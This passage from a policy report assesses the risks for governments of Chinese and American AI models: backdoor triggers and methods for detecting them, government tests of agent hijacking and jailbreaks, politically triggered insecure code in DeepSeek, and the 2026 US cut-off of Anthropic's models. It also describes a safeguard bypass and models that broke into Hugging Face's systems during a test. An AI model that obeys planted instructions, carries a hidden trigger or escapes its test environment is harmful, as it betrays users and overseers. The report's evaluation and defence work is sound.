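Nationality should predict censorship best, because a country's content rules apply to all its developers. It should predict safety training less well, since companies under the same law can put very different amounts of work into it.

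A tester who finds a trigger may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these natural trojans in the same way as a planted trigger. A saboteur might also be able to pass off a planted trigger as an accident.

### American and British government tests

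The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

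The gaps in security were larger. In one test, attackers planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

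These results point to weak safety training. A government that planted a trigger would want the model to obey only its own operatives, whereas the DeepSeek model obeyed almost anyone. Either flaw could leak a user's password, but a buyer can find weak safety training with ordinary tests and reduce the danger by limiting the AI agent's permissions.

Nine months later, a model from a different Chinese developer resisted hijacking much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. Against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and across ten software tasks it never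 refused to help write a working attack. A buyer who assumed that GLM-5.2 shared R1-0528's weakness to hijacking would have been wrong.

American models can also behave dangerously. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems during a test with reduced safeguards that was supposed to be isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation and the lack of enforced limits, and a developer in any country could make those mistakes.

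#### CAISI's interest in the results

CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Readers therefore have a reason to check what CAISI chose to test and how.

In the GLM-5.2 comparison, for example, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, while testing the American models with their providers' filters in place. This was fair for a buyer choosing between the products as they come, but it makes it harder to tell how well each developer trained the model itself.

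CAISI has also published results that help Chinese companies sell their models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. But CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although its abilities were about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI probably would not have published this if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

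#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added a second government, Britain's, to the testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has less reason than an American agency to promote American products, though Britain is a close US ally.

The two bodies measured how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

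They also gave the models a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

| | Average step reached | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. However, the comparison favors the American models on ability, because the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The network had no active defenders, and the testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

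The assessment did not include a search for hidden triggers. A ministry could use it to judge how much harm an attacker might do with Kimi K3, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether someone had tampered with the model.

### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike, an American security company, came closer to looking for a trigger when it tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. Its researchers ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not influence the results.

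The researchers compiled 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer in the model's standing instructions, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The description was irrelevant to the task. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model scored the security of the answers. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it correctly identified vulnerable code 91 percent of the time.

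R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when given no description of the customer. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made its code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes planned a complete answer in its reasoning before refusing.

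In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site had a password system and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

The Tibet result is about eight percentage points above the 19 percent baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 percent. Each version of the description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 35, so three or four of the 121 versions might show one. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because chance would not concentrate the bad results on subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive. Errors by the AI judge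 could explain that pattern only if the judge reacted to the same words.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. The insecure code would then be a side effect of censorship, but it would still harm a human-rights group that used the model, and the group could easily miss it.

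A smaller model showed the same pattern, often more strongly. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers. A buyer who checked only the origin of the base weights would have called it American and missed the problem.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure software. However, it published its list of descriptions and the pattern of its prompts, so other researchers can repeat much of the test. CrowdStrike knew which subjects to try, but a saboteur would choose a trigger that is much harder to guess.

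### Censorship and national slant

On the political questions in CAISI's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. According to iHLS, the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern appeared in both English and Chinese.

Some models' answers depend heavily on the language of the question. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish ministry that tested the model in Spanish would find few such answers, so an agency that serves Chinese-speaking residents would need to test it in Chinese.

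*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it answers evasively. It reports that DeepSeek R1's censorship appears in several languages and passes to models trained on its answers. The censorship must therefore be at least partly in the weights.

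Soft censorship is harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift toward soft censorship among Chinese models that interpret images. A buyer who only counts refusals could mistake this shift for a reduction in censorship.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) links language models' guardrails to the ways authoritarian states control information. China is not the only such state. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) lists reports of state intervention or politically aligned models in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and warns that private companies can impose their own agendas in the same way.

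American models have political leanings too, although no law requires them. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT 630 political statements and found that its answers were closest to the positions of the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands. This was probably ordinary bias from its training data and the people who rated its answers. Later versions may answer differently.

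There is less research on European models. Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked models from companies in several regions, including Mistral in France, to describe controversial political figures. Western and non-Western models differed in their judgments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But nationality was only one of several influences on the answers. Western models also disagreed with each other about subjects such as inequality, and the same model could judge a person differently in English and in Chinese.

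A government can measure this kind of slant with fairly little effort by asking the model a few hundred questions in the languages the government uses. It does not need to infer the slant from the provider's country, though the country is a good guide to which questions to ask.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. They are right about hidden triggers, because the tester does not know what to look for. Researchers have several specialised methods for finding such triggers, and how well they work depends on whether the tester has the model's weights.

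A customer of a hosted service can only send prompts and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways to find planted triggers under that limit, using six open-weight models. Repeating the same prompt revealed a trigger in 0.83 percent of attempts. Feeding the model's answers back to it as new prompts raised the rate to 2.16 percent, or about one in 46. A patient tester could run that many attempts, but both methods failed on one of the six models.

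Testers who have a model's weights can do better. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with triggers that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with triggers for insecure code.

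These are good results on small models. The largest had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the results, because it hosts other companies' open-weight models and gains when customers trust them.

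Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the material used to plant the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in a model they had tampered with themselves. They developed another method, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

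The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, the rankings for nine suspect models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. For one of the nine, an ordinary Qwen model from Alibaba, the method ranked politically sensitive subjects well above chance. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide a trigger from it without weakening the trigger. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so their task was easier than a real search might be.

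Another approach examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had changed the weights more slowly than usual. A corrected version still flagged every tampered model in that run but none of the clean ones. Buyers seldom know how a developer trained a model, so they could easily get similar false alarms. The method also needs clean models for comparison, which are hard to find for a model as large as Kimi K3.

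Testers may not have to guess a trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the harmful behaviour. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a careful attacker might train the model to ignore near misses.

A government that hosts a model can also monitor its internal activity during use. In controlled experiments, simple monitors detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure. They needed no information about what triggered the misbehavior. It is unknown whether they would work as well against a trigger planted by a state.

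Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models. They found that analysing the weights became less effective as models grew. Working backwards to the trigger was the most successful method in their competitions, but it required a lot of computation. They conclude that the huge number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for today's largest models. IARPA's programme ended with a call for more investment in the field, so Reese and colleagues had a reason to stress what remained unsolved. The newer results weaken their conclusion for small models, but nobody has shown that it is wrong for the largest.

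### What a clean result is worth

The quality of a test affects how much nationality matters, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5 percent of models from a distrusted provider contain a hidden trigger, compared with 0.5 percent from a trusted one. Suppose also that a test finds 30 percent of triggers and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound models.

Out of 10,000 models from the distrusted provider, 500 would have a trigger, and 350 of those would pass. Of the 9,500 without one, 9,405 would pass. The chance that a passing model has a trigger is therefore 350 out of 9,755, or about 3.6 percent. The same calculation for the trusted provider gives about 0.35 percent.

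| Invented example | Distrusted provider | Trusted provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before testing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Risk after passing a test that finds 30% of triggers | 3.6% | 0.35% |
| Risk after passing a test that finds 95% of triggers | 0.27% | 0.025% |

The weak test barely changes the distrusted provider's risk. The strong test cuts it to about 0.27 percent, lower than the risk from a trusted provider whose model is untested. The distrusted provider remains about ten times as risky as the trusted one after either test, but the strong test shrinks the difference from 4.5 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. For many uses, a buyer could then reasonably give more weight to price and performance.

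A buyer should also investigate a failed test before accusing anyone of sabotage. With the strong test, about 83 percent of the distrusted provider's models that failed would have a trigger. For the trusted provider, the figure would be only 32 percent, because so few of its models have triggers that false alarms would outnumber real ones.

The 5 percent is the hardest number to defend because there are no confirmed cases to count. Officials have to estimate it from a government's powers and motives, and a sceptic could reasonably choose 0.1 percent. Estimates of a test's quality are also uncertain, because researchers measure it on triggers they planted themselves, and a state that knew about the test would try to plant a trigger that the test misses.

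Nationality therefore matters most where testing is weakest. Tests for jailbreaks, hijacking and political slant are good enough that a buyer should rely mainly on each model's results. Tests for hidden triggers work well on many small models, but nobody knows whether they would find 30 or 95 percent of the triggers in a frontier model. For code in a power station or a weapons system, a distrusted provider's nationality is a good reason for caution even after a clean test result.

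The same uncertainty affects foreign buyers of American models. A European ministry with enough computing power can examine Kimi K3's weights with any method that works on a model that large. It cannot do this with a closed American model, so it has to rely more on trust in the company and the United States.

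## The risk that a foreign government cuts off access

A ministry that relies on a closed American model can use it only as long as the US government allows. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, and within hours nobody in any country could use them.

### Three ways to lose a model

Revocation risk is the danger that a foreign state or provider withdraws access to a model that a user depends on. Governments worry most about withdrawals ordered by a foreign state, because the usual remedies do not work. After a technical failure, the provider wants to restore the service. A provider that retires an old model usually gives notice and offers a newer one. But a provider under a government order may have to cut off customers it wants to keep. Woodward and Rogoyski note that ordinary plans for supplier problems had not allowed for this.

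| | Technical failure | Commercial withdrawal | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | Fault or cyberattack | Provider retires a model or closes | Foreign state's security or political decision |
| Notice | None | Usually weeks or months | None in June 2026 |
| Who can restore access | Provider | Provider | Foreign government |
| Protection from a second supplier | Good | Good | Poor if the same state has power over both |

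### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, under its Project Glasswing programme. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each request) stopped it from doing most cybersecurity work.

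On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees in Anthropic's offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

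Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that weekend to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost every day.

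On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick also kept the power to change the list of partners at any time and to reimpose licensing, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

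The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and faster warnings about misuse.

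Project Glasswing's foreign partners, which had been using Mythos 5 to protect their networks, waited longer to regain access than people who used Fable 5 for everyday tasks such as writing emails. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when these partners could use Mythos 5 again.

### How export law reached a running model

The Commerce Department normally publishes changes to its export rules, often after inviting comments. It can act much more quickly by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an immediate licence requirement on a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

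The order covered Anthropic's own staff because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that gives a foreigner access to controlled technology on American soil counts as having sent it to the country the foreigner comes from. If an Indian engineer without permanent residence opens a controlled model in San Francisco, the company has exported it to India.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's first letter. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

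Whether remote use of a model is an export at all is disputed, because a customer in Paris only sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The department probably lacks that power now, since the bill would otherwise hardly be necessary.

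Rozenshtein still considers the government's legal position plausible. Export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer could contain such information, for example working code for a cyberattack. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, which most foreign customers were not requesting. To justify a complete ban, the department would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users.

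Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using rules about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which left a court little time to rule. In November the department issued a rule on remote access to chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule does not settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

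The legal doubts give a foreign ministry little protection. A provider that faces criminal penalties will probably obey an order before challenging it, so even an unlawful order could cut off access for weeks.

### The case for the order and against it

The White House's former AI adviser, David Sacks, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only after it refused. He accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

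Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report rests on a single source.

Anthropic gave its side in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in a later account. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable found several flaws this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi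 K2.7.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat much of the comparison, since most of the models are public. The government published no evidence of its own. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, the order kept very little from Chinese hackers, at least for this technique.

Officials may have been thinking about a future bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, so someone who fully defeated those safeguards could use Mythos's hacking capabilities. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually defeat them broadly. This is a good argument for pausing Fable until its safeguards improve, but it applies to American users too. Export law let the Commerce Department act within a day, but only against foreigners. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign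 ones.

The two sides disagreed less about whether the government should have such a power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes an awkward contrast between the order and a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, which told American security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depend on. The government then made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments were using to protect themselves.

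### Allies and the "trusted partners" idea

In response, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others' technology is one "that can be unplugged overnight".

Britain had more reason than most countries to expect special treatment. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can buy computing power and train experts but cannot buy a guarantee of access to American models.

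G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates had raised with Lutnick a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban.

Whether Washington approves whole countries or individual organisations matters a great deal to a ministry in another country. A British ministry could plan on having access if Washington approved Britain as a country. If Washington approved organisations one at a time, the ministry would have to apply, and it could lose its approval even if relations between the two governments had not changed.

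At a closed lunch during the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), but the lunch produced nothing binding. In their joint statement, the leaders promised to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe and the United States had a common interest in people and businesses being able to use the best models safely (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

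Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his second letter, but for organisations he had approved himself. In early July Washington was still deciding which NATO members could use Mythos, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the allies' complaints stayed off the formal agenda in Ankara. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for releasing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

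Allies did sign other agreements with Washington. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI technology, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted. In November, Britain, India, Japan and five other countries signed a further agreement under Pax Silica, according to the Thai news site RYT9. India's signature suggests that the June shutdown had not deterred it from working with Washington. But the agreement aims to protect AI technology and its supply chains from China, not to guarantee the signatories access to American models. As of December, no formal G7 scheme was publicly known to have followed.

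### What China could hold back

A government that adopts Chinese models to avoid American control may find that Beijing also plans to restrict access. Cheung and Wang describe a system of tiered governance that would keep the most sensitive Chinese models in China. The House committees similarly warn that Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access, though neither source describes a published ban.

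China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had gone through this process by the end of 2025. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could turn the process into a control on foreign access with a few additions, such as a rule on whether weights may cross the border. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might restrict access if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

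Beijing could cut off a hosted service as abruptly as Washington did. It could not recall weights that foreign users had already downloaded, so those users would fall behind gradually as their copies became outdated. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a government that kept using such a model for another year would be about 20 months behind, assuming the frontier kept advancing at the same pace.

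### The chokepoint argument

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a general explanation for how a few companies' products can give their home governments so much power over other countries. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In a well-known example of the chokepoint effect, SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

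Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument to frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from the two countries. The American surveillance powers described earlier create a panopticon effect, and the June order closed a chokepoint.

The order was an unusual use of a chokepoint because the United States demanded nothing from the countries that lost access. It could still make demands when it restores access, since it can choose who gets a model back and on what terms. An American rule from January 2025, withdrawn before its main parts took effect, would have sorted countries into three tiers and given 18 close allies the best access to chips and model weights. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

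An allied government can stop using an American model more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. Banks stay on SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry can change models without waiting for anyone else, and often needs only to adapt its software and test the replacement. The US government's leverage over foreign users therefore depends mostly on how much better American models are than the alternatives.

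### Why Europe built its own GPS

Governments, even allied ones, may build their own systems when they can't rely on a promise of access, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites, and China built BeiDou. The possibility of a cut-off was enough to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on the three projects combined.

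Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

Galileo is an encouraging precedent in one way, because Europe did get its own system. But it didn't offer its first services until 2016, and Europe could take that long because a position fix accurate enough in 2000 was still useful in 2016. Language models become outdated much faster. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country trying to match today's best model would probably be behind again by the time it finished.

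Most phones now use signals from several satellite navigation systems at once, so their owners would hardly notice the loss of one. That may be a better guide for AI policy than the budget of Galileo, Europe's own system. Software that can switch between AI models offers similar protection at far less cost than training a national model, provided that no single foreign government can cut off all of them.

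### Whether June was an exception

One objection to this planning is that the shutdown was a one-off. It lasted less than three weeks, and American companies earn too much abroad to accept many more like it. The circumstances were also unusual, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. On this view, customers of Google or OpenAI had little risk of losing access.

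Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they know it works. They could cite OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restricted release to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said such vetting should not become the long-term default.

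This is good evidence that the government would keep controlling who gets the newest models first, and weaker evidence that it would switch off models already in use. A ministry that has to wait for GPT-5.6 can keep working with GPT-5.5. The delay could still hurt a ministry defending itself against attackers with better tools, but a delay is easier to plan for than a sudden loss of access.

Earlier government testing should also make sudden withdrawals less likely, because officials can raise objections before customers depend on a model. Testing does not rule them out, though. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, three days before banning it for foreigners.

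### Whether open weights make the problem go away

Another objection is that controls on models are pointless now that capable models are free to download. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists what happened after the shutdown. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

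These companies must have started building their models before the order, so it affected their marketing more than their research. Graylin and Rosenwasser's better evidence is the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. The Chinese share of its traffic rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, since the order came only in June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models much more easily than a ministry with a three-year contract can.

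The objection also confuses two questions. As Woodward and Rogoyski say, it is an argument against the controls, "not against the dependency". Open weights may well defeat Washington's aim of keeping dangerous abilities from hostile states. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, and it largely gave up by 2000 because anyone could copy the software. But a foreign ministry that is cut off from a model it needs for its work can still lose months before a substitute catches up.

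Open weights reduce the damage from a cutoff if a ministry already has a copy of the model and somewhere to run it. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* claims that no country can suddenly ban an open model. That is true of copies abroad, but a government can restrict its own companies' use and hosting of such models, as Washington has considered doing with Chinese ones. A ministry that rents an American company's servers to run Kimi K3 could then lose access to that model too.

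Rio's city government could also have trouble getting chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule added licence requirements for advanced computing chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. The city can keep its model whatever the US government decides, but it might need American approval for new machines to run it on.

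### What a cut-off would cost

An agency can roughly estimate the expected loss from a cut-off and compare it with the cost of preparing for one. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of a cut-off that lasts 19 days, as the one in June did, the expected loss is 0.10 × 19, or 1.9 days a year. A fallback model that can do 80 percent of the work would reduce that loss to 0.38 days, or about nine hours.

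The 10 percent is a guess, since there has been only one such cut-off. At 2 percent the expected loss without a fallback would also be 0.38 days, and at 30 percent it would be 5.7 days.

A cut-off causes no loss in most years and then stops work for almost three weeks, so it is harder to work around than these small yearly losses suggest. Many offices put up with a service that is down half a percent of the time, or about 1.8 days a year, but those interruptions are short and staff can work around them. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 65 percent.

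The average is even more misleading if cut-offs tend to come during crises. Suppose losing the model for a day does an agency 1 unit of harm normally and 50 units during a major cyberattack, and such attacks fill 5 percent of the year. A lost day then does 3.45 units of harm on average if cut-offs come at random (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50), but 50 units if they come only during attacks.

| When cut-offs happen | Expected yearly cost, no fallback | With a fallback that does 80% of the work |
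|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.6 units | 1.3 units |
| Only during crises | 95 units | 19 units |

The expected number of lost days is the same in both rows, but the cost is more than 14 times as high in the second.

Cut-offs may tend to coincide with crises. The US government restricted Fable and Mythos because it feared cyberattacks, and a wave of attacks on an ally could make it more anxious about who was using American models just when the ally needed them most. A war or a serious trade dispute could have the same effect. However, the US government might make an exception for an ally under attack. It exempted certain organisations in June, although this took two weeks and American organisations came first.

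The fallback could also do worse in a crisis. A model that handles 80 percent of an ordinary week's work may fail at the hardest tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw before an attacker does. If it could do only 40 percent of the crisis work, the expected cost in the bottom row would be 57 units instead of 19. Other customers who lost the same model would also be looking for replacements, so an agency that planned to rent accelerators might find none available. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly practising the switch to the fallback, but an agency that practised only on routine work would not know how much of its crisis work the fallback could do.

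## How governments choose between foreign and domestic models

An agency that wants a fallback for a cut-off has to decide where to get it, and it faces the same decision about its main model. Governments have four broad options:

- Buy hosted access to a closed model from a company in a country they trust.
- Download a foreign open-weight model and run it on domestic infrastructure.
- Build a domestic model, or pay a local company or university to build one.
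- Spread the work over several models from different providers.

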